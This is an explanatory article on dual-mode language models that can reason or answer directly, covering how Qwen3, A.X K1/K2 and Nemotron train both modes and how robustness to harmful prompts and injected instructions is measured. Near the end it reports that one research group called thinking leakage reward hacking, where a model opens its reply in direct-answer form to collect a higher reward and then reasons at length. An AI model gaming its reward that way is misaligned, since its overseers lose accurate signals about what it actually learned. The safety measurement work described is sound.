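# Dual-mode language models: thinking and non-thinking in one model, and whether merging them weakens robustness

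## What a dual-mode model is and what robustness means

A dual-mode language model can answer a question either immediately or after writing out its reasoning at length. A setting selects the mode, and the same weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) produce the text in both modes. Many sources call such a model "hybrid" or "hybrid-thinking". Qwen3, a family of downloadable models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, is a standard example, and its successors still work this way.

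A dual-mode model is convenient because a developer can serve both quick replies and slow, careful ones from one system. But weights trained for two behaviours may be easier to attack, mislead or derail than weights trained for one. This concern can mean at least three different things, and each needs its own test.

### A chat is one long text

A language model takes a text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat models work the same way, and *Chat templates*, a guide from the open-model host Hugging Face, treats this as the main thing to understand about them. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a "base model", which will continue any text. Developers then train it further on text in the form of conversations to make a chat model.

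A chat template is a small program that turns a list of messages into the single string the model reads. It marks where each turn begins and ends, and usually finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Models learn these markers in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers, and each would do much worse with the other's. Software can also write the first words of the reply and let the model continue from them, which is called prefilling and is used heavily in mode switches.

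After pretraining, developers mostly use two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, they teach the model to imitate example answers by adjusting its weights so that each token of an example becomes more probable given everything before it. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity to minimise as the average over examples of −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the answer's token at position t, and π is the probability the model gives that token.

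Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts but no example answers. In GRPO, the algorithm behind Qwen3's reasoning training, the model makes several attempts at a problem and each one gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If two of four attempts earn 1 and two earn 0, the first two get a result of +1 and the others get −1. If all four earn the same reward, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

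An instruct model is trained to answer directly. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, an intermediate text that works through the question step by step. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against reading the word "reasoning" more literally than that. DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, learned to write its traces through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, yet the model learned to backtrack and correct itself. However, training that ignores the content of the trace also does nothing to keep harmful content out of it.

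### Two modes, one set of weights

A dual-mode model has had both kinds of training in the same weights. Qwen3, for example, was trained first to reason and then to answer directly. *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies image-reading models, but its definition also fits text-only ones. Given an input x and a mode m, a model π with weights θ samples a response y from π_θ(· | x, m). In thinking mode, y is a pair (z, a), where z is the trace and a is the answer that follows it. In non-thinking mode, y is only a.

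Both modes use the same parameters θ, and the model is only conditioned on m, which in practice is a few tokens of text. Turning thinking off does not disable any part of the network. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model family, describes thinking as "a request-time flag of the chat template rather than a separate model".

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the flag can change a model's answer to the same question. Qwen3-8B was given a problem from AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition. A triangle ABC with AB = 5, BC = 9 and AC = 10 is inscribed in a circle. The tangents at B and C meet at D, and the line AD cuts the circle again at P. The length AP is a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the task is to find m + n. In thinking mode, the model began its trace with "Okay, so I need to solve this geometry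 problem", tried several steps, interrupted them with "Wait", and eventually reached AP = 100/13 and answered 113. In non-thinking mode, it left the trace empty, began its response with "Step 1", and answered 51.

The right answer is 113. (If M is the midpoint of BC, then AP × AM = AB × AC = 50, and AM = 13/2.) One problem is weak evidence, but the same difference appears across AIME24 as a whole, where the model scored 63% in thinking mode, using about 11,400 tokens per answer, and 24% in non-thinking mode, using about 4,100. Partway through the visible text of its wrong answer, the model also wrote "Wait — this is not correct". Reasoning of this kind in an answer that should have been direct is called mode leakage, and it suggests that the two behaviours are not fully separate.

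### The kinds of switch

The simplest way to switch modes is with a flag in the message. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a user can type /think or /no_think, and if a long conversation contains several flags, the model has learned to follow the last. Because this behavior is learned, its reliability depends on the training. Alibaba's model card, which NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* reproduces, calls this a "soft switch".

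The card's "hard switch" is in the template. When a developer turns thinking off there, the template opens the assistant's turn and prefills an empty thinking block made up of an opening tag, a blank line and a closing tag. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) contrasts this with the template of QwQ, Alibaba's earlier reasoning model, which always prefilled only the opening tag and so forced the model to produce a reasoning trace. The empty block works because Qwen3's fine-tuning data contained many direct answers that followed such a block. Later models mostly keep some version of this idea. The settings in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) include the same on-off argument for Qwen3.8-27B and a choice between "chat" and "thinking" for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

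A similar trick works on reasoning models that never had a second mode. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) uses a baseline that prefills a fake one-line thought saying the thinking is finished, after which the model answers. The output looks like non-thinking mode, but it isn't one in the sense used here because nobody trained the model to behave well when its thinking is skipped this way. A safety result from such a setup is therefore weak evidence about a real dual-mode model.

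A token budget gives finer control. In Qwen3, the software running the model counts the tokens in the trace, cuts it off at a chosen limit and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. The model then answers from its reasoning so far. Qwen's developers report that they never trained the model to do this and that the ability emerged when it learned both modes. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that older Claude models also take a budget, which the developer sends as a number with each request.

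Two results from late 2026 show that changing the thinking budget does not always move a model smoothly from one mode to the other. *Sanzaru* (2026) ran Qwen-3.8-Flash through 216 episodes of a team task about a simulated bomb. Success rose from 20.4% with thinking off to 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Yet the capped setting produced more wrong actions than no thinking, 109 against 97, and its success rate rose because teams ran out of time less often. A budget of zero can also differ from turning thinking off. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), an empty thought gave the Qwen3.5 models exactly the same prompt as thinking off. For Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 models, the two prompts differed by a line or a flag, and those models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with the empty thought.

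Effort levels are coarser and more common in recent products. Qwen3.8-27B offers low, medium and extra-high effort on top of the on-off switch, according to its August 2026 model card. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have five or six settings each, by Raschka's count. In Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the effort level controls how much work goes into the whole response, not just the trace, and a separate parameter controls thinking.

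### Routers, and models that choose for themselves

Two related designs look the same to a user as a dual-mode model. The first is a router. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes the original release as a fast model, a separate reasoning model and a component that sent each question to one or the other. The two models have separate weights, so training the reasoning model cannot change the fast one, and merging had no effect on GPT-5's robustness. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "routing", but for a classifier that picks between the two modes of a single model. Such a system is still dual-mode.

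The second related design is a model that decides for itself, in its own output, whether to open a thinking trace on each request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, current Claude models work this way. They skip thinking on simple tasks at low effort and always think at the highest effort levels, and a phrase in the prompt can make thinking more or less likely. Several of the newest, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject any request to turn thinking off. One product can combine this design with routing between models. In GPT-5.1, the Instant model could decide when to think while an Auto setting still routed between models, and Willison admits in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* to having been confused by this.

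A model that decides for itself when to think also holds both behaviours in one set of weights, so merging could weaken its robustness too. This is harder to test because if the model thinks about some harmful requests and not others, differences between the two groups of answers could come from the requests rather than the thinking. Most of the research therefore uses models with an explicit switch.

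### What robustness means

"Robust" covers at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Most of the literature on dual-mode models is about refusing harmful requests, including when someone attacks the model by rewording a request or adding text around it to get past the model's training. Researchers run a fixed set of harmful prompts and have a judge, usually another model, label each response. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) uses three common sets: 313 prompts from StrongReject, 450 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from HarmBench. When a judge gives a score between 0 and 1, the study uses 0.5 as the cutoff.

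The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that yield an unsafe response, so lower is safer. If 30 of HarmBench's 200 prompts do, the rate is 15%. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so an improvement in this rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that the model refuses.

Measuring the robustness of a dual-mode model takes two further numbers. The mode gap is the difference in attack success rate between the modes. The dual-mode safe rate, which Wang and colleagues define in *One Model, Two Modes*, is the share of harmful prompts that get a safe answer in both modes, so it is the relevant measure when an attacker can switch modes. Neither number determines the other. If 100 harmful prompts produce 30 unsafe answers in thinking mode and 15 in non-thinking mode, the mode gap is 15 percentage points. The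 dual-mode safe rate is 70% if all 15 prompts that fail in non-thinking mode also fail in thinking mode, and 55% if none of them do.

Whether the judge reads the reasoning trace or only the final answer can also affect the measured rate of harmful responses. A trace can contain harmful material even when the answer is a clean refusal, so if the judge is consistent, counting the trace can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. Outside testers cannot always include the trace, since Anthropic's interface, for example, never returns Claude's raw reasoning, only a summary or nothing.

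Ignoring injected or distracting instructions is a separate ability. A web page that a model is summarising may contain an instruction to do something else, whether planted by an attacker or there by chance. The user has asked for nothing harmful, so the model should continue the summary rather than refuse. The natural measure is how often the model obeys the stray instruction or gets distracted from its task. Attack success rate as defined above does not capture this, and doing well on one measure is weak evidence of doing well on the other.

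Robustness can also mean reliability on ordinary tasks, with no adversary involved. Each mode has its own failures. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that on a fair number of prompts, the thinking variants of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never closed their reasoning trace and kept going until they ran out of room. Mellum2's developers had to impose a cap of 32,000 tokens to get usable scores. Larger models in the same families stopped much more dependably, and the developers guess that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning, a cause unrelated to merging. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 with thinking disabled can occasionally print a tool call as ordinary text instead of making it.

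### Three claims and the comparison each one needs

"Merging the modes weakens robustness" can mean any of the following:

1. One mode of a dual-mode model is less safe than the other.
2. A dual-mode model is less robust than a single-mode model.
3. The merging itself caused the difference.

A tester can check the first claim with only one model, by running the same prompts with thinking on and off and comparing the results. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because developers recommend different sampling settings for each mode. For Qwen3.8-27B, they recommend a temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing tokens) of 1.0 with thinking and 0.7 without, plus a penalty on repetition only when thinking is off. Following this advice changes several things at once, but using the same settings for both modes means testing at least one in a configuration the developers don't recommend. There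 is also little reason to expect one answer for all models and attacks. *One Model, Two Modes* finds thinking mode more vulnerable in all three of the image-reading models it tests, while *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), averaging over 32 models, finds it safer under harder attacks.

Testing the second claim requires comparing thinking mode with a separate reasoning model, and non-thinking mode with a separate instruct model. Crossing these pairs would confuse the first claim with the second. The available models usually differ in far more than merging. Wang and colleagues (2025) begin by comparing Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but these models come from different generations, and Qwen3 was pretrained on about twice as much text. Such a comparison can help a developer choose between two released models, but it can't explain why they differ.

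Testing the third claim requires matched models, which share the same base, data and training and differ only in merging. The same 2025 paper does this on a small scale by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one on reasoning examples, one on direct answers and one on a mixture. On MATH500, a set of 500 school mathematics problems, the dual-mode model's direct answers were about 255 tokens longer than the instruct model's in the unmatched comparison and about 2,540 tokens longer in the matched one. On AIME24, the gap was larger in the unmatched comparison, at 2,332 tokens versus 271 in the matched one. The training recipes differ too much for one figure to correct the other, but the spread shows that factors besides merging had a large effect on answer length.

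Even a "matched" comparison involves a choice about how much data each version gets. Each of the three versions was trained on 80,000 examples, so the mixed one, with five reasoning examples for every four direct ones, got only about 44,000 reasoning examples and 36,000 direct ones. If it does worse in some mode, the cause could be interference, meaning harm that training one mode does to the other, or just less training in that mode. Doubling the mixed model's data would remove that doubt, but the model would then have had more training overall, which could also affect the comparison. These experiments tested mathematics, so testing the third claim would require the same design with harmful prompts in place of the geometry problems.

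Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a dual-mode model has an attack success rate of 20% in thinking mode and 10% in non-thinking mode, so the first claim is true. If a matched reasoning model also has a rate of 20% and a matched instruct model has a rate of 10%, merging has not changed robustness, and the gap comes from reasoning in that model family. Now suppose the rate is 25% in both modes and 10% for each matched single-mode model. Merging has then weakened robustness, even though there is no gap between the modes.

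## How two modes are trained into one model

Developers have no standard way of putting both modes into one set of weights. Alibaba taught Qwen3 to reason first and added direct answers afterwards, although for a time it went back to releasing separate models. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company, made one model by averaging the weights of two others, then trained that model's successor on reasoned and direct answers together. NVIDIA deletes the reasoning traces from a small share of its training examples. A weakness caused by one of these methods may be absent from another, so any general claim about merging needs to account for how the models were trained or combined.

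### Qwen3 learns to reason first

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lays out four stages of training after pretraining. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through all four.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time, so the first stage, the "cold start", teaches the model basic long reasoning. The developers collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of software tests. They used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove problems whose answers are hard to check. They also removed problems that this model could solve without reasoning, because easy problems might teach the new model to guess. The reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The developers discarded solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, signs of guesswork, or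 reasoning that disagreed with the final answer.

At this stage, the developers used supervised fine-tuning on a small selection of the surviving solutions. They kept the number of examples and training steps low to leave the model room to improve in the next stage. The resulting model wrote long traces but did not yet reason especially well.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,995 problems, each paired with an automatic check on the answer. The problems had to be new to the model, varied, and as hard as possible while still learnable, because a problem on which every attempt fails provides no training signal for GRPO. Over 170 training steps, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the AIME24 mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1. After this stage, Qwen3 was a reasoning model with no non-thinking mode.

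### Thinking mode fusion

The third stage adds direct answers. The developers continued with supervised fine-tuning, this time on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples.

The developers generated the thinking examples with the stage-two model itself. They had it attempt the problems from the first stage and kept only the attempts that passed their checks, a procedure known as rejection sampling. They did this to protect the reasoning the model had just learned. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own text, so training on that text changes the weights only a little. Training on a different model's traces would shift the weights towards imitating that model.

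The developers curated non-thinking examples for a much wider range of tasks, including coding, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing, question answering and role-play. They assessed the answers with automatically generated checklists. They also increased the share of translation tasks to help with languages that have little training data. The report doesn't give the size of either set or the ratio between them.

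Suppose a training question is "What is 17 × 24?" In the thinking example, the user's message is that question followed by /think. The response has an opening thinking tag, a trace such as "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408", a closing tag, and then the answer, 408. In the non-thinking example, the user's message ends with /no_think instead, and the response has the same two tags with nothing between them, followed by 408.

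The empty block gives every response in the training data the same structure, with the tags first and the answer after them. Some thinking examples have no flag, which makes thinking the default.

For longer conversations, the developers scattered several flags at random through the user's messages and had the response follow the last one. If a user types /no_think in the first message, /think in the third and nothing in the fifth, the model should think before its fifth reply. So a developer cannot rely on /no_think in the system message, since a user's later /think overrides it. Prefilling the empty block avoids this because the thinking is already closed when the model starts to write.

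Fusion may also explain why Qwen3 can answer from a trace that the software has cut short, although nobody trained it to. Fusion trains the model to answer after the closing tag from whatever came before it, either a complete trace or an empty one. A half-finished trace falls between these two cases, and the developers think this is why the model learns to handle it. This is plausible, but they do not compare the fused model with the stage-two model under the same cutoffs. The sentence that the software inserts at the cutoff may also help the model answer.

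The fourth stage, general reinforcement learning, produces the released dual-mode model. It covers more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following, tool use and obeying the mode flags. Fixed rules score anything a program can check, such as format. When a reference answer exists, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the response by comparing it with that answer. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores responses to open-ended requests.

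### What each stage gained and cost

Alibaba tested Qwen3-32B after the second, third and fourth stages. The table gives eight of the thirteen benchmarks, and higher scores are better throughout.

| Benchmark | Stage 2, thinking | Stage 3, thinking | Stage 3, non-thinking | Stage 4, thinking | Stage 4, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
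| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 50.4 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| CounterFactQA (noticing false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 66.4 |
| LengthCtrl (writing to a set length) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
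| ToolUse (calling tools correctly) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

Fusion improved thinking mode on most everyday tasks. The largest gains were 10.9 points at noticing false premises and 8.0 points at writing to length. The losses were small and mainly on difficult mathematics and programming, where thinking mode's scores fell by 1.9 and 1.2 points. The mathematics test, AIME24, has only 30 problems, which the developers ran 64 times each, so 1.9 points is a little over half a problem per run.

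General reinforcement learning, the fourth stage, continued the same pattern in thinking mode. Scores rose by 15.1 points on tool use and 6.6 on following instructions, but fell by another 0.5 on AIME24 and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench. Non-thinking mode improved on almost every benchmark, and its only loss was 1.0 point on MMLU-Redux. The model also became much more reliable at switching modes. On a test of conversations with randomly placed flags, its score rose from 88.7 after fusion to 98.9 after the fourth stage.

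The developers suspect that the model lost points on AIME24 because training on a broader range of tasks weakened its specialised skill at hard problems, a loss they accepted in exchange for versatility. If they are right, a reasoning model trained on the same general tasks, with traces, would have lost about as much. Interference from the new mode is another possible cause, and the two can't be separated in these results because fusion introduced the second mode and the broader tasks at the same time. There is also no matching Qwen3-32B trained only to answer directly, so the results can't show whether training for the thinking mode interfered with direct answers. None of the thirteen benchmarks measures refusal of harmful requests.

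### How the smaller Qwen3 models inherit both modes

Alibaba trained six smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distillation instead of the four stages. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". In the first phase, the teachers answer prompts in both modes and the student imitates the answers. In the second phase, the student writes its own responses in either mode, and the developers adjust its weights to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. They measure the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

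Adhinarta and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning also minimises a KL divergence, but on text from the teacher. On-policy distillation trains on the student's own text, so it corrects the mistakes that this student makes.

For Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation worked better than reinforcement learning and took about a tenth of the GPU time. After the first phase, the model scored 55.0 on AIME24. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4 in 1,800.

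Researchers often experiment on these smaller models because they take little compute to run, and the triangle problem in the previous section came from Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B's two modes were copied from a larger model. If one of them is easy to attack, the weakness could come from fusion in the teacher, from the copying, or from the student's size. Experiments on Qwen3-8B alone can't separate these causes.

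### A.X K1 averages two models

SK Telecom's A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, began as two separate models. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the developers fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained model on 2.91 million direct answers and another copy on 4.60 million examples of reasoning. They then combined the weights with this formula:

θ_init = α · θ_think + (1 − α) · θ_non-think, with α = 0.8

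Here θ_think stands for the reasoning model's weights, θ_non-think for the instruct model's, and θ_init for the combined model's. If a weight is 0.50 in the reasoning model and 0.10 in the instruct model, its value in the combined model is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42. The same calculation applies to every weight. It may give a sensible result because both models started from the same checkpoint, so a weight in one is likely to play a similar role in the other.

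Averaging was attractive because it needs no training. The ratio of thinking to non-thinking data strongly affects how well a dual-mode model controls its modes, and testing each ratio requires another training run. SK Telecom set α high so that the combined model would keep most of its reasoning ability for the later stages to build on. It chose 0.8 empirically with the Korean company KRAFTON AI, but does not publish results for other values.

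The averaged model performed reasonably well, but the developers report that simple averaging can confuse the modes. The model may write long reasoning when the user has asked for a direct answer. It may also produce malformed thinking tags, or open a thinking block and never close it. Software uses the closing tag to find where the trace ends and the answer begins, so if the tag is missing, the user may see the trace, or see no answer at all.

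To fix this, SK Telecom fine-tuned the averaged model on what it calls a mode-overlap dataset, in which the same prompt appears once with a reasoned response and once with a direct one. The company says this greatly reduced the format errors without hurting performance, but it gives no error rates.

The next stage was reinforcement learning on instruction-following prompts, again with a thinking and a non-thinking version of each. The reward adds a correctness score, +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, to a format score, which is −1 if the thinking tags are broken and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with broken tags therefore gets 0, while a wrong answer with proper tags gets −1.

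The finished model is weaker in non-thinking mode, but the gap is much larger on one test than on another. On IFBench, which tests following unusual instructions, it scores 64.7 with thinking and 44.3 without. On IFEval, a more familiar test of the same ability, it scores 80.4 with thinking and 78.6 without. SK Telecom did not publish scores for the two parent models, so we can't tell how much of either one's ability was lost in the averaging.

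### A.X K2 trains on both at once

For A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters, SK Telecom dropped the averaging and fine-tuned a single model on both kinds of example from the start. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), thinking examples can dominate this training because they are much longer, and the model then starts to reason even when the user has selected non-thinking mode.

Earlier developers had tried to prevent this by limiting the amount of thinking data. The report cites one model with about 1.5 thinking tokens for every non-thinking token. A.X K2's ratio is about 13 to 1, and its developers instead rely on pairing each prompt with both a thinking and a non-thinking response. If all the mathematics questions in a dataset had thinking traces and all the casual questions did not, a model could learn to choose its mode from the topic and ignore the switch. When the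 same question appears both ways, the model can only use the switch to determine which response to write.

The published counts suggest the pairing was less complete than this description implies. A.X K2's fine-tuning data contains about 6.69 million thinking examples and 2.36 million non-thinking ones. Even if every non-thinking example had a partner, only about 35% of the thinking examples could be in one-to-one pairs. For agent tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps, the main training stage had 1.6 million thinking examples and about 36,000 non-thinking ones, so the topic was still a good clue to the mode. The A.X K2 report mentions non-thinking counterparts for "selected reasoning prompts", which fits these numbers better.

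The developers then ran reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts over several stages. They sampled the two modes about equally throughout, a very different balance from the fine-tuning data. They also added a reward for correct format and kept checking for mode confusion, to make sure the switch still worked after this training. Controlled experiments that change only the ratio or only the pairing are a better guide to which of these choices mattered.

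### Nemotron deletes the traces

NVIDIA creates non-thinking examples by removing the reasoning trace from some of its fine-tuning examples and keeping the final answer, so it needs no separate set of direct answers. For Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, it did this to a random 3% of the examples, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The full set had more than 7 million examples, so a little over 200,000 would be non-thinking. For the smaller model before it, the share was 10%, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

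The direct answers in Nemotron's training data are therefore the endings of reasoned responses. The model that wrote them worked through each problem first, and Nemotron has to learn to produce the same answers without that reasoning. Qwen3's curated non-thinking examples were not necessarily written this way. It is unclear whether training on such answers makes non-thinking mode better or worse, and neither NVIDIA report tests this.

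NVIDIA also trains for early stopping rather than relying on it to emerge by itself. After the main fine-tuning, it ran 350 more steps in which it cut 12% of the model's own traces at random points and trained the model to continue from there. It also added a low-effort mode, with examples from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B making up 2% of the data.

A change to the training loss deals with something close to the fault that SK Telecom found. NVIDIA's developers first fine-tuned the model by averaging the loss over all output tokens:

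L_tok = (sum of the loss on every output token) ÷ (total number of output tokens)

Using only this formula made the model noticeably worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. In a second stage, they averaged within each conversation first and then across conversations:

L_samp = average over conversations of (the conversation's total loss ÷ its number of output tokens)

In a batch of two conversations, one with 10,000 output tokens and one with 100, the short conversation has about 1% of the influence on the weights under the first formula and half under the second. Switching to the second formula restored the model's performance on short outputs while keeping its reasoning. Non-thinking examples made up 26% of A.X K2's data, but with a ratio of 13 to 1, they had only about 7% of the influence if its developers averaged over tokens.

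Broken thinking tags have also remained a concern at NVIDIA. The company's October 2026 report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, describes a specialist video model trained with a strict format penalty. Any response without exactly one properly closed thinking block loses its whole reward and gets a training signal of −5. With the developers' groups of 16 attempts, ordinary GRPO cannot give a training signal below about −4. A correct answer in a broken format therefore scores lower than any wrong answer in the correct format, the reverse of A.X K1's reward.

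### Merging by distillation

The same report describes a newer way to combine models, in which NVIDIA trains several specialists, for instance in reasoning, agent tasks and conversation, and distils them into one student. The student writes a response, the specialist for that kind of prompt acts as the teacher, and each token gets a score of log π_T − log π_S, where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and student give it. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the score is about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

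NVIDIA's specialists differ by subject. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained distinct specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, including one with no thinking, by varying the length penalty and the space available for reasoning. It then distilled more than ten teachers into one model. DeepSeek says this largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with averaging weights or mixed reinforcement learning, but its account of the method gives no direct comparison to support that.

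NVIDIA found that during distillation, some of Nemotron 3.5 Super's benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell while others were still rising. The developers therefore split distillation into two stages and trained the quickly improving skills first. In the second stage, they used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher for those skills to keep them from declining.

### Where safety training enters

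A developer could train the model to refuse harmful requests in both modes, or in only one and hope that the behaviour carries over to the other. Most of these reports do not make clear which approach the developer took.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* names no safety training in its four stages. The closest is the part of the fourth stage that uses human preferences, but its stated aims are helpfulness, engagement and style. Alibaba labeled its pretraining text for safety, among other qualities, and used the labels to help choose and mix the data, but this was before the model had any modes. *DeepSeek-V4* also names no safety stage in its description of post-training.

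These models may have had safety training that their reports don't mention. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* doesn't describe any, but according to the report on the model's successor, A.X K1's fine-tuning included a dedicated set of safety examples. That later report doesn't specify whether the examples covered both modes.

A.X K2 is the best documented of the group. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* lists 34,083 safety examples with reasoning and 48,777 without, together about 0.9% of the fine-tuning data. To make the reasoned examples, the developers sorted prompts into 50 combinations of subject and task, wrote a safety specification for each, and had a model reason from the relevant specification to an answer. They filtered out unsafe responses and excessive refusals. Later stages of reinforcement learning added adversarial prompts, with a judge that rewards safe and informative answers instead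 of refusal alone. Both modes appeared about equally often in reinforcement learning, so this safety training probably reached both, although the report gives no separate count for the safety prompts.

In A.X K2's fine-tuning, however, safety examples make up about 2.1% of the non-thinking data and 0.5% of the thinking data. SK Telecom later found in its own tests that the model was easier to attack in thinking mode. The difference in safety data is one possible reason, but nobody has tested this by training a version with equal shares.

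To build the safety data for *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA first chose a type of response for each risky prompt, such as a refusal with a short explanation, or an answer to the harmless part of a request that ignores malicious content. It then generated a short trace about why the prompt might be unsafe, and an answer that follows from the trace. The prompts include instructions planted in other material, so this training also addresses the second kind of robustness, ignoring injected instructions. Two reinforcement learning tasks followed, one to reduce over-refusal and one to resist attacks.

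*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that NVIDIA largely reused Nemotron 3 Ultra's safety data for Nemotron 3.5 Super, with additions on demographic bias and on dangerous chemical, biological and similar material. None of the specialists that NVIDIA distilled into the model is a safety specialist.

NVIDIA does not say whether the safety tasks in Nemotron 3 Super's reinforcement learning ever ran with reasoning off. In fine-tuning, if the random 3% of examples without reasoning traces was spread evenly over all the data, only about 3 in every 100 safety examples showed the model how to respond safely without reasoning first. Its non-thinking mode would then depend heavily on safe behaviour carrying over from the examples with traces.

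## How training one mode affects the other

Behaviour carries over between modes. The clearest case is mode leakage, where a model still reasons in its visible answer when thinking is turned off. Researchers have studied this mostly on mathematics problems, and some trained matched models to measure the effects of merging.

A tester can see leakage in a single model, but to show interference, the harm that training one mode does to the other, the tester needs to compare it with a second model trained for only one mode. Leakage can also help, because a model that works through a problem in its visible answer may get it right more often, although a user who wanted a quick reply has to wait longer.

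### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure is answer length. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode used 1,365 tokens per answer on GPQA's science questions, compared with 775 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Length alone is ambiguous, because a longer answer may simply explain more.

They therefore also counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which suggest that the model is reconsidering something. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B wrote 83,703 of them in thinking mode and 646 in non-thinking mode, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote none. The published scores imply ten answers per problem, which works out to about 17 such words per thinking answer and one for every eight non-thinking answers. The count misses any reasoning that doesn't use these words. It is also unstable, since two evaluations of the same training recipe gave counts of 522 and 1,535.

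As a third check, the researchers used another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to classify each answer as containing no reasoning, reasoning inside the thinking block, or reasoning outside it. They report that it found reasoning outside the block in 92–100% of the direct answers from three Qwen3 models, far more than the word count would suggest. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives the same percentages but applies them only to answers that the word count had already flagged, which would be a much weaker result. GPT-OSS-20B found no reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers, so it doesn't flag everything.

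Higher accuracy is a fourth sign of leakage, and the easiest to misread. A model that becomes more accurate in non-thinking mode after training may have learned to answer directly, or it may have started writing out its reasoning in the answer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines dual-mode models after reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode and attributes a large part of the improvement to leakage. It intervenes on the weights, internal activations and individual attention heads, and finds that the training made thinking-mode behaviour easier to express in non-thinking mode.

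Researchers disagree about whether this is progress. According to *Thinking Leakage* (2026), a related audit, one earlier group called it reward hacking, because a response that opens in the non-thinking format earns the higher reward for direct answers even if it then reasons at length. Another group saw a similar effect in Qwen3-4B and interpreted it as unlocking a latent ability. *Thinking Leakage* argues that a dual-mode model already offers that ability in thinking mode, so getting it in non-thinking mode too is not by itself an improvement in direct answering. That seems right for anyone who wants the switch between modes to work, though a user who only cares about correct answers may not mind the extra reasoning.

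### Three models from one base

Wang and colleagues ran the best test of what merging does. They trained three models from Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 80,000 examples each, with the same learning rate and number of passes over the data. The table shows the models' results on MATH500.

| Model | Mode | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | "Wait" and similar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
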